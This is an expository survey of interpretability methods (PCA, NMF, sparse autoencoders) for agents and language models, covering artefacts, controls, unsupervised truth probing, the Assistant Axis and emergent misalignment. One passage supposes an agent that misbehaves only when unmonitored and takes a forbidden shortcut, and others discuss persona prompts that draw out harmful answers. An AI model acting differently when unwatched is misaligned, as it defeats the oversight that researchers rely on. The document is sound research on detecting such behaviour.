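A memory that receives random inputs and loses a fraction α of its contents at each step resembles an ordinary random walk for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, or about 50 steps when α = 0.01. It then wanders at a fixed distance from the origin, and the neat curves in its PCA plots eventually break up. The risk of being misled by these curves is therefore greatest for short episodes and for memories that forget slowly. If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component picks out the drift and the others behave as before.

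A plot that resembles a random walk doesn't prove that the process was random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein were mainly interested in how a network's weights change during training, and they found curves very similar to a random walk's in the middle of training an image classifier that was learning successfully. In an agent, the two ends of a parabola might still correspond to real phases of a task, but the plot isn't evidence that they do.

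Small delays can create false structure in another way. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all follow one signal z(t), each with its own strength aᵢ and time shift τᵢ. For small shifts,

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t),

so PCA finds one component that follows the signal and another that follows its rate of change. If the signal rises and falls once, plotting the two against each other gives a loop. In the brain recordings, the shifts probably came from combining different sessions. In an artificial network, researchers record all units at once, so any delays are real, but the loop would still represent one signal instead of two. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, attribute such mistakes to the fact that PCA optimises a statistical property of the data, which need not agree with the most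 intuitive explanation.

### Controls for PCA plots of memory

The most basic control is an untrained network with the same architecture, and it is worth running in two ways. Letting the network act for itself, as Kutscher and colleagues did, tests whether training matters. Feeding it the observations recorded from the trained agent is a stricter test, because the inputs are identical and any difference must come from the weights. Several random initialisations are necessary, because the scale of the initial weights affects whether the network contracts.

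To test for the random-walk artefact, one can shuffle the changes between consecutive states and add them up again from the same starting point. Shuffling the time steps themselves would not work, because PCA returns the same components for any order. The path rebuilt from shuffled changes has the same steps and endpoints as the original, so a closed loop stays closed, but the order of events is lost. If PCA on the rebuilt path gives an equally smooth loop with similar shares of variance, the shape of the original loop is not evidence about the agent's routine. To test for the effect of delays, one can simulate units that all carry the same signal, each with its own small time shift, and compare the resulting components with the real ones.

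Testing components on held-out rollouts can reveal whether they merely fit one path. Components that reflect how an agent's memory works should explain a similar share of the variance in rollouts not used to compute them. By contrast, the first two components of a random walk explain 76% of its variance, but if its steps are spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, they would explain only about 0.2% of the variance in a second, independent walk. The held-out rollouts should include different levels and starting points, because components that merely fit one path would also explain much of the variance in a near-copy of it.

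Perturbing the recurrent state can then test whether the agent uses the structure in the plot. If the plot shows a loop, one could replace the current state with the state from halfway round, without moving the agent. If the loop drives the routine, the agent should start acting as though it were halfway through the routine. If the memory only follows the observations, the state should soon return to the part of the loop that matches the agent's surroundings, with little effect on its actions. To test the components themselves, one could change only the part of the state that lies in the plotted plane and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

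## Can a safety-relevant concept lie outside the leading components?

A researcher can miss a safety-relevant concept because it barely affects the leading components. PCA ranks directions by variance, and NMF fits its factors to reduce the total squared error. Neither method measures how the agent uses an activation, so a concept that determines whether the agent behaves safely may not appear among the first ten components or factors.

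### Variance is not importance

Suppose that a feature is present on a share p of all time steps. When present, it adds a vector of length a to the activations, always in the same direction, and otherwise it adds nothing. The variance it contributes is

a²p(1 − p).

A feature present on half of all steps at strength 1 contributes 0.25 to the variance. One present on 1 step in 1,000 at strength 5 contributes 25 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.025. The rare feature is five times as strong when it appears, but it contributes only a tenth as much variance. To match the common feature's variance, it would need a strength of almost 16.

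Now suppose that a layer has thirty of the common features and one of the rare kind, all independent and in perpendicular directions. The rare feature explains 0.3% of the variance and comes last. A researcher who keeps enough components to explain 90% of the variance will keep 28 and discard the rare feature. That feature might trigger the agent's emergency stop, but the activation matrix doesn't show that. If the later layers became twice as sensitive to it, the agent would act differently on the same observations, but this layer's activations would not change.

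The comparison is even less favourable to the rare feature in NMF, which doesn't subtract the average. A feature adds a²p to the mean squared activation, which is 0.5 for the common feature and 0.025 for the rare one, a ratio of 20 to 1. A feature that is always present at strength 1 has no variance, so it doesn't affect PCA, but it adds 1 to the mean squared activation. With only a few factors, NMF will tend to use one for this constant background before it uses one for the rare feature.

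Many safety-relevant concepts are rare, such as a person stepping into a robot's path. Others depend on a combination of conditions. Suppose that an agent is unmonitored on 10% of steps, that a forbidden shortcut is available on 10%, and that the two are independent. Both hold on 1% of steps, and these may be the only steps on which the agent misbehaves. If each feature equals a when active and 0 otherwise, a feature for the combination has a variance of 0.0099a², compared with 0.09a² for a feature that detects just one of the conditions.

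A rare concept can still appear in the leading components if the network responds to it strongly enough. At strength 20, the feature present on 1 step in 1,000 would contribute 0.4 to the variance and rank first. But a researcher usually doesn't know in advance how strongly a network responds to the concept.

### Concepts missing from the recordings

A short recording may not contain the concept. If a concept appears on 1 step in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 independent steps will miss it 37% of the time. Steps from the same rollout are not independent, and rare events tend to occur on consecutive steps, which makes a miss more likely.

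A concept that never appears in the recordings has p = 0 and contributes no variance, however strongly the network would respond to it. PCA cannot distinguish among directions without variance, and including them does not reduce NMF's reconstruction error. Longer recordings help with rare concepts but not with ones that the recording conditions rule out. For example, if an agent behaves differently when unmonitored and researchers monitor every rollout, the recorded activations contain no examples of the unmonitored behaviour.

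PCA and non-negative matrix factorisation also cannot separate two concepts that always occur together, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun until researchers moved the coin.

### Networks give simple features more variance

Even a common concept can end up in a late component if it is hard to compute. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, A. The hard feature depended on four others:

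(W + X + Y + Z) mod 2,

which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The remaining inputs were noise. The networks learned both features perfectly, as measured on new examples, and reported each through its own output.

*Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the outputs, while the hard one explained around 5%. Both features were present half the time, so rarity can't explain the gap. The network represented the easy feature more strongly. A tenfold difference in variance corresponds to roughly a threefold difference in strength.

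In a plot of the first two components, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature wasn't visible. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature didn't recover until they kept at least four components. When they instead dropped the leading components and kept the rest, accuracy fell first on the easy feature, and it took the removal of more components to lower accuracy on the hard one.

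With one easy feature, the hard feature appeared in the third component. Each additional easy feature pushed it one component later, so with four it appeared in the sixth. A realistic network may compute hundreds of features, so the researchers expect that some complex but important ones would not appear in any typical plot.

Adding or subtracting enough of the hard feature's low-variance direction reversed the network's answer about that feature on every example without affecting its answers about the easy feature. This took a smaller change than reversing the answers about the easy feature. Small changes along a low-variance direction can therefore have large effects.

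The order of learning partly explains the gap. Networks usually learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. The gap also arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spread its variance over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap vanished.

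In another experiment, features present in 10% of examples had less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks again learned them all perfectly. The researchers suggest that frequent features receive more training updates. But some of this gap would exist even if the networks responded equally strongly to both kinds of feature. If each feature shifted the activations by *a* when present, the variances would be 0.09*a*² and 0.25*a*², so the result doesn't by itself show that networks respond more weakly to rare features.

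The preference for easy features has exceptions. With the optimiser Adam and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature. One type of image classifier represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. These networks were also small and trained on labelled examples, and nobody has run the same controlled comparison on an agent. Lee's study of robot policies at least suggests that low-variance components can matter in agents, since one policy did worse without the last 10% of the variance.

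The 2025 paper warns of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the most easily detected features and neglect others that also matter. Interventions don't fully solve this, because researchers usually use methods such as PCA to choose what to intervene on. A successful intervention shows that a component matters, but doesn't rule out that the remaining components matter too.

Giving every component equal attention doesn't solve the problem either. The two-output network has 64 units in its last hidden layer, and at most two of the 64 directions can affect its answers. Most low-variance directions in that layer are noise, and finding the one that matters requires some information about behaviour.

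Lampinen and colleagues add the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A system can therefore use information systematically while storing it in a form that no simple analysis could read. Trained networks are unlikely to work this way, because such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, but the example shows that important information is not guaranteed to be easy to see.

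### Searching for truth without labels

Language models offer a practical way to test whether a leading component represents the concept a researcher wants. A model may output a common misconception even though its activations contain information about the right answer. Reading that information directly could help detect dishonesty, but people can't provide labels for training a probe on questions they can't answer.

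Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed using pairs of texts. They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?", add "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, and record the activations φ⁺ and φ⁻. In a simplified picture,

φ⁺ = c + y + st and φ⁻ = c + n − st,

where c is the effect of the question, y and n are the effects of the words "Yes" and "No", t is a direction for truth, and s is 1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is. The difference is

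φ⁺ − φ⁻ = (y − n) + 2st.

Taking the difference between the two texts' activations cancels the question's own contribution, however much variance it has. Subtracting the average difference over many questions then removes y − n, if the two answers are correct equally often. Only 2st is left, so the first principal component of the differences is t, and the sign of a question's score on it gives the answer. In practice, the differences also contain anything else that changes between the two texts.

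This PCA method was a simpler variant of the one the paper is best known for, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ or p⁻, by minimising

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Averaged over five models and ten data sets, the first principal component gave an accuracy of 70.1% and CCS gave 71.2%. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. A classifier trained on labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained much information that both unsupervised methods missed. Since the sign of a component is arbitrary, Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two labellings was more accurate. That choice requires some knowledge of the answers and prevents any score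 below 50%.

The success of the first component suggested that truth was prominent in these activations. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that something else could easily replace truth in that component. They gave the language model Chinchilla 70B film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. PCA then separated the two words, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The word must have changed how the model responded to the answer, because any effect that was identical in both texts of a pair would have cancelled.

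A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, PCA and CCS predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. The first three components still showed smaller groups that matched the sentiment, but sentiment was no longer the main source of variance. The researchers note that the methods may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer, and not anything about her beliefs.

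PCA mostly still identified the correct topic under one of the distractions, a prompt explaining that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes tracked Alice's answers instead. A character's view doesn't always dominate, but nothing in PCA prevents that from happening.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the CCS objective doesn't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. If h is 1 when a question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the objective zero. Consistency alone therefore can't explain CCS's success, though the theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property or that training would find it. In the experiments, CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would predict.

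*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the texts of a pair, their wording, and implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. Distractions can be more prominent than knowledge, so the paper proposes dividing the pairs into clusters and normalising each separately to remove them too. The same problem can affect methods that don't use activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that looks for a consistent set of answers to a task. It did no better than guessing when the "better" of two poems was secretly the one that mentioned the sun.

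Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when they asked about accuracy, the first principal component and nearly every other method followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. The exceptions combined the first 128 or 256 principal components, which suggests that useful information about accuracy lay beyond the first component. They also tried the clustering method on some of their data and saw no reason to change their conclusions.

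Canavan and colleagues then tested rare and absent concepts by looking for malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. In the simplified picture above, if one answer is correct for a share p of the pairs, the variance due to truth is 16p(1 − p) times the squared length of t. This multiple falls from 4 when p is 50% to about 0.16 at 99% and zero at 100%.

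When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, no method that learned from these sets scored above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every safe sequence ranks above every malicious one. A probe trained on labelled examples of a much easier task, rather than on the unbalanced data, scored 0.87 with the larger of two models but only 0.67 with the smaller.

Their results on school mathematics problems are an exception. PCA did worse when every training solution was correct, as the arithmetic predicts, but it did at least as well as with balanced data when every solution was wrong. Perhaps the model responded more strongly to some errors than to others, which would leave variance along t even though s never changed. Whatever the reason, a concept that looks constant to the researcher may still vary in the activations.

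### Leading components that did track a safety-relevant trait

In other cases, the first component has been useful for safety. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the characters language models can adopt. Developers train a model to behave as a helpful assistant, but it can still play other roles, including some in which it will give harmful answers.

The researchers asked three open-weight models to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 responses per character. The researchers removed responses in which the model didn't play the part, averaged the activations over the rest, and ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 vectors per model.

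The first component ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' default assistant was almost at the edge of the range on this component, but well inside the range on each of the next nine. The order of the roles on the first component was very similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues interpret this component as similarity to the assistant.

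The "Assistant Axis" is defined more directly, as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Pushing activations towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful answers. Pushing activations the other way made the models more likely to claim a different identity. Repeating these experiments with the first component gave similar results, so intervening on a leading component changed safety-relevant behaviour in these models.

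The researchers also tried changing activations only when they moved too far from the assistant. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a chosen minimum, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

It raises h's score to τ if the score is below τ, and otherwise leaves h unchanged. In two models, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of general ability. The researchers chose the layers and τ by comparing many settings on the same tests, so these results may slightly overstate the benefit.

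The first component worked less well than the direct average for this purpose. In another model, Llama 3.1 70B, the component didn't clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others, so Lu and colleagues recommend the direct average. The axis also doesn't measure harm itself. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across roles, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful responses was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

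A newer study, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), tested the effect of removing leading directions during training. Training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. To look for directions that might explain this, Nadaf ran the same response through a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. Nadaf then used singular value decomposition to find the four leading directions of the differences between the two sets of activations.

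These directions came from the model before any harmful training. Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout that training. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while adding a random vector of equal length did not.

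This is strong evidence that the directions influence the behaviour. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the method may have blocked the harmful training in general and not just its spread. Random directions are also a lenient control, because the activations have 5,120 dimensions and a few random directions capture almost nothing of what the model normally represents. Finally, all the results come from a single model.

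*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a more demanding control in a follow-up to the work on the Assistant Axis. A change in activations can move a model along an axis just because the two point in similar directions. The study therefore measures how far randomly chosen features move the model along the axis, fits a line that predicts this movement from each feature's similarity to the axis, and checks whether the feature of interest moves the model further than the line predicts.

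### How chosen data change what PCA can find

The positive results depended on how the researchers selected the data. In ordinary conversations, their persona components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues attribute the rest to things such as content and syntax. Every character had answered the same questions, so averaging removed much of that variation before PCA. PCA on ordinary conversations could easily have produced a different first component.

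The simplest way to apply this to an agent is to give rare situations more weight. For the feature present on 1 step in 1,000, repeating its rows 100 times raises its share of the data to about 9%. At strength 5, its variance rises from 0.025 to about 2.1, well above the common feature's 0.25. The same change makes NMF more likely to produce a factor for it. A researcher could select the rows without a label for the concept, for instance by using the CoinRun team's measure for finding surprising moments.

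Matched pairs go further because they can cancel a strong irrelevant signal completely. The imaginary warehouse robot chose its route by a small lamp, but changes in lighting caused most of the variation in its activations. A researcher could record each scene under identical lighting, once with the lamp on and once with it off, and subtract one set of activations from the other. This cancels the effect of the lighting to the extent that the effects of the lamp and the lighting are additive.

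PCA's centring step subtracts the average difference, so it removes any vector that the lamp always adds. The remaining variation in how the robot responds to the lamp might be mostly noise. In that case, the average difference is the better summary, as it was for the Assistant Axis. Alternatively, the researcher can reverse the order of subtraction in a random half of the pairs, so that the differences point in opposite directions and centring leaves them almost unchanged. Burns and colleagues didn't need this step because the correct answer was sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No".

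Someone has to suspect that a concept matters before building contrast pairs around it, so this approach loses part of PCA's appeal. The two examples in each pair must also differ only in that concept. If the lamp makes a noise when it switches on, the leading direction may represent the noise, just as PCA picked out Alice's opinion instead of the film review. The researcher can check this by testing the direction on pairs built differently, such as with a silent lamp or a visibly locked door.

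## How do PCA and NMF compare with single neurons and sparse autoencoders?

Sparse autoencoders have become a standard alternative to PCA and NMF for finding concepts without labels. They return thousands of directions instead of a few dozen, so a rare concept is more likely to get its own direction. A researcher can also skip decomposition and read individual neurons. The best approach depends partly on how many concepts the network stores in a layer.

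### Three features in two dimensions

Under superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units. Suppose that a layer has two units, and that the network represents a key, a door and a lamp as three directions 120° apart:

key = (1, 0), door = (−0.5, 0.87), lamp = (−0.5, −0.87).

To detect the key, a later layer can compute ReLU(h · key). This equals 1 when only the key is in view. When only the door or the lamp is in view, h · key is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The same method works for the door and the lamp, so two units are enough for three features as long as only one is present at a time. With the key and the door both in view, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both readings fall to 0.5. With all three in view, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as for an empty room. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active together.

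PCA can't recover these feature directions because a layer with two units has at most two principal components, which must be perpendicular. If each feature appears alone and equally often, every direction in the plane has the same variance, so PCA could return any perpendicular pair.

NMF can use more factors than there are units, but the extra factors cannot reduce its reconstruction error. For example, in a ReLU layer with two units, the factors (1, 0) and (0, 1) already reproduce every possible observation exactly.

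### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a long list of feature scores, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. For an activation vector h, the encoder computes m scores,

f = ReLU(Mh + a),

and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions,

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

The directions d₁ to dₘ, each of length 1, form the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrix M, the vectors a and b, and the dictionary to minimise the average of

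‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise halving every score and doubling every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

In the example, the penalty is needed to identify the features, because a dictionary with the four directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can also reproduce the key, the door and the lamp exactly. That dictionary uses two active features each for the door and the lamp, with scores of 0.5 and 0.87, so its average penalty is 1.24λ, compared with λ for a dictionary of the three true directions.

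An encoder can compute the wrong scores even when the dictionary is right. One that computes ReLU(h · d) for each direction gives the correct scores when only one feature is present. When the key and the door are both present, it gives each a score of 0.5 instead of 1, so the reconstruction is half as long as the original.

Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. For example, *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot policies, uses a dictionary of 2,048 features and keeps the 64 highest scores for each activation vector.

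| | PCA | NMF | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | At most one per unit | Usually far fewer than the units | Usually several per unit |
| Weights in a direction | Any sign, perpendicular to the other directions | Never negative | Any sign |
| Scores | Positive or negative | Never negative | Never negative, mostly zero |
| What the method minimises | Squared error | Squared error | Squared error, with few active features |
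| Same data, new random start | Same result | Result may change | Result may change |

The table describes the standard forms, and each has variants.

### PCA and NMF against single neurons

Most comparisons with single neurons come from image classifiers. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image network. In one of its later layers, 42 components explained 80% of the variance, compared with 2,782 neurons for the same share. In most layers, removing the leading components also reduced the network's accuracy more than removing the neurons with the highest variance.

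PCA maximises explained variance, so removing 42 components takes away more of the variance in the activations than removing 42 neurons does. This partly explains both results. A fairer test would remove equal amounts of variance.

Their user study doesn't have this problem. For each component or neuron, 22 people saw two rows of images, one ordered from low to high scores and one shuffled, and picked the row with the coherent transition. In every layer, they did better on average with components than with neurons. This shows that people could see something change along a component, but not that they could say what it was.

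*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, tested whether decompositions recover known answers. It used a bank of 28 artificial filters that respond to stripes and differ in three properties: the width of the stripes, their angle, and the order of dark and light. PCA found two of the properties and missed the angle. NMF found none. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent and does not require the directions to be perpendicular, found all three.

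In the first layer of GoogLeNet, ICA found all seven properties that the researchers expected, and PCA found five. They judged the results by eye, knowing what they hoped to see, and they warn about confirmation bias. The test is also hard for NMF because angle and width vary continuously, while NMF looks for parts that are present or absent.

NMF did better in a larger experiment. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people for a version of Zimmermann and colleagues' task, in which people choose which of two new images activates a unit more. Some participants judged NMF factors instead of neurons. The main experiments matched the strongly and weakly activating example images by category where possible, so that people couldn't solve the task just from what the images depicted.

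In ResNet50, participants were right 85.1% of the time for factors and 76.2% for neurons. In VGG16, an older network, they were right 81.5% and 77.1% of the time. The factors' scores tended to rise with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38.

Colin and colleagues also measured how closely each factor matched a single neuron, on a scale from 0 (equal weight on all neurons) to 1 (all weight on one). The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, which is consistent with more superposition in ResNet50. People did not find either network clearly easier to interpret from single neurons, but they found ResNet50 easier to interpret from factors. A ranking of networks by interpretability can therefore depend on the choice of directions.

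The experiment favoured NMF in one respect. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, ran NMF with ten factors on the layer's activations for those images, and kept the factor that most often had the highest score. This gives a clean pattern from preselected images, but it doesn't show how readable the factors would be if NMF were used to summarise the whole layer at once, as it was for AlphaZero.

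### Semi-NMF against sparse autoencoders

The most direct comparison between matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders comes from language models. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) uses layers from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. Each semi-NMF feature keeps only the largest 1% of its weights, positive or negative.

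They compared these features with publicly available sparse autoencoders, which had been trained on far more data. They also compared them with sparse autoencoders they trained themselves, using the same data and the same number of features as semi-NMF.

To test detection, they had another language model describe what each feature responded to, then write five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. If ā is the average over the sentences in a group of each sentence's highest cosine similarity to the feature, the score is

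log(ā for fitting sentences / ā for neutral sentences),

which is positive when the feature matches the fitting sentences better. More than 75% of the semi-NMF features had positive scores. Overall, semi-NMF was comparable to or better than the public autoencoders, and better than the ones trained on the same data.

In the steering test, Shafran and colleagues checked whether the features affect what the model writes. They gave the model the opening "I think that" and amplified one feature at a time, at seven strengths and with both signs. A language model graded the continuations from 0 to 2 for how strongly they expressed the concept, and again for fluency. Semi-NMF with 100 features beat both kinds of autoencoder in every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method, the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation for 72 neutral sentences from the average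 for 72 sentences about the concept.

This is good evidence that a simple factorisation can find directions that influence a model, but the comparison has weaknesses. The researchers think the small autoencoders would have improved with more tuning. The public autoencoders have much larger dictionaries, and the test used 100 of their features, chosen at random. These features are likely to represent narrower concepts than the 100 patterns that best summarise a whole data set, and narrow concepts may be harder to introduce into a sentence that starts with "I think that". The researchers also tested fewer than 500 semi-NMF features, so it isn't clear whether the method still works with thousands.

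Another experiment, on GPT-2, shows an advantage of building features from neurons. The features for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each also had some of its own. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the model's raw scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying only the neurons specific to Monday raised the score for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the scores for the other six days.

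PCA has done less well in language models. Barez and colleagues report that it scored below most alternatives, including sparse autoencoders, on a benchmark of steering and concept detection. It can beat sparse autoencoders at finding where a model stores certain information, but generally trails simple supervised methods. Earlier work on the same kind of benchmark found that simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders at steering, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform such baselines.

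### Few comparisons on agents

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to chess programs, puzzle-solving agents and robot policies. They usually compare the autoencoders with single units, random directions or probes. There seems to be no published study comparing sparse autoencoders with PCA or NMF on the same trained agent.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far, on robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They trained dictionaries with four times as many features as the layer has dimensions. A fixed rule gave a feature a name, such as "gripper closing next", if the named condition held almost every time the feature was active. The name counted only if it also held, with a precision of at least 0.9, on recordings that weren't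 used to choose it.

In the OpenVLA policy, many features' names still applied in new starting positions and on a new task. The same rule produced no valid names for single neurons, random directions or the features of an untrained copy of the network. Holding a feature at a high value while the simulated robot ran moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92.

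Single units did better in two other policies, where some of them tracked the upcoming movement in the part of the network that produces the actions. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that every interpretable feature the sparse autoencoders found already existed as a single channel. On features that predict actions, the autoencoders' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was on average 5.9% lower than that of the channels. Linear probes that could use all the channels did about as well as the individual channels.

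*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of the same kind of network, inspected every channel by hand and labelled most of them, leaving 21 unlabelled. The CoinRun agent is similar, since each of its NMF factors was nearly a single channel. Small convolutional agents may have little superposition to undo, at least in some layers.

Results without a baseline, such as those in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), are harder to interpret. The researchers trained a small Transformer, partly by reinforcement learning, to sort shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. The agent typically tried one rule and switched if its first move failed. Features with a precision of at least 0.8 covered 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape and all the decisions involving a given bucket.

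The perfect figure for buckets was easier to reach because a decision counted as covered if any of the selected features was active. Together, the features selected for a bucket were right only 51.3% of the time. Tan and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action from its features, which pushes the features towards encoding the chosen bucket. They didn't test whether changing a feature changes the agent's choice.

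### Curves that one direction can't hold

Sparse autoencoders still represent each feature as a single direction, but quantities such as the position of a robot's gripper vary continuously and may trace a curve through the space of activations. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with a helix. A sparse autoencoder covers the helix with many features, each active on a short stretch, and a researcher has to work out afterwards that these features belong together.

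The study's alternative gives each feature a small block of directions, usually three, that switch on and off together, so one block can hold the whole helix. To compare the methods, the researchers placed two objects at opposite ends of a table, told the robot to pick up one, and searched for the smallest set of features that would redirect its reach towards the other. They measured the effect of changing those features as a share of the effect of replacing the relevant activations entirely.

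In the layer that represents what the camera sees, the block method needed about 20 features and achieved 84.6% of the full effect, while the sparse autoencoder needed about 36 and achieved 97.3%. Each block contains three directions, so the block method used about 61 directions in total, and using fewer features doesn't mean making a smaller edit. The two methods were closer in the other two layers tested.

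The researchers still use PCA to choose axes for plotting the contents of a block, which is much easier than separating every concept in a layer.

### What larger dictionaries leave open

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries of directions. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, measures this by pairing each direction from one run with a direction from the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. It then compares the average similarity with that of two random dictionaries of the same size, because the best match among thousands of random directions is usually somewhat similar by chance.

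Two runs can find the same information even when their features have low similarity. If one run describes a plane with two perpendicular directions and another describes it with the same pair turned by 45°, the matched similarity is only 0.71. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds more generally that the spaces features span are easier to reproduce than the individual features, which depend on the random start. Allowing fewer active features made dictionaries more stable but lowered the explained variance. Some unstable features also helped with reconstruction, so discarding them all would lose information.

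High similarity can be misleading too. A variant called the archetypal sparse autoencoder seemed to give much more stable features, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that its runs all began with the same dictionary, so their agreement couldn't show that the method was stable. In the robot study, the two fits of the OpenVLA dictionary started from different random weights and shared 81% to 83% of their named features. That is encouraging for the named features, but it isn't evidence that the rest are stable.

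PCA's results don't depend on a starting point, so *DUNE* (2026), which includes PCA and sparse autoencoders among its baselines, refits PCA only when the sample of data changes. Shafran and colleagues did not test how much their semi-NMF features depend on the starting point.

An untrained network is as important a control for sparse autoencoders as it is for PCA plots, because a sparse autoencoder will return a dictionary for any set of vectors, and people may find patterns in some of its features. The OpenVLA result is reassuring because the untrained copy produced no valid names. But the naming rule was strict, and a looser procedure, such as describing what each feature's strongest examples have in common, might not distinguish the two networks as clearly.

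Nor does a sparse dictionary identify which features the agent uses. Like PCA and NMF, the standard sparse autoencoder counts all reconstruction errors of the same size equally, including those that have no effect on the agent's actions. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* therefore also tests an error that depends on the output. If e is the reconstruction error and g is the gradient of the log-probability of the recorded action with respect to the activations, the weighted error is the average of

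(e · g)².

Errors in directions that don't affect the action add nothing to the training loss. Training with this loss reproduced the activations less accurately but preserved the policy's action probabilities better.

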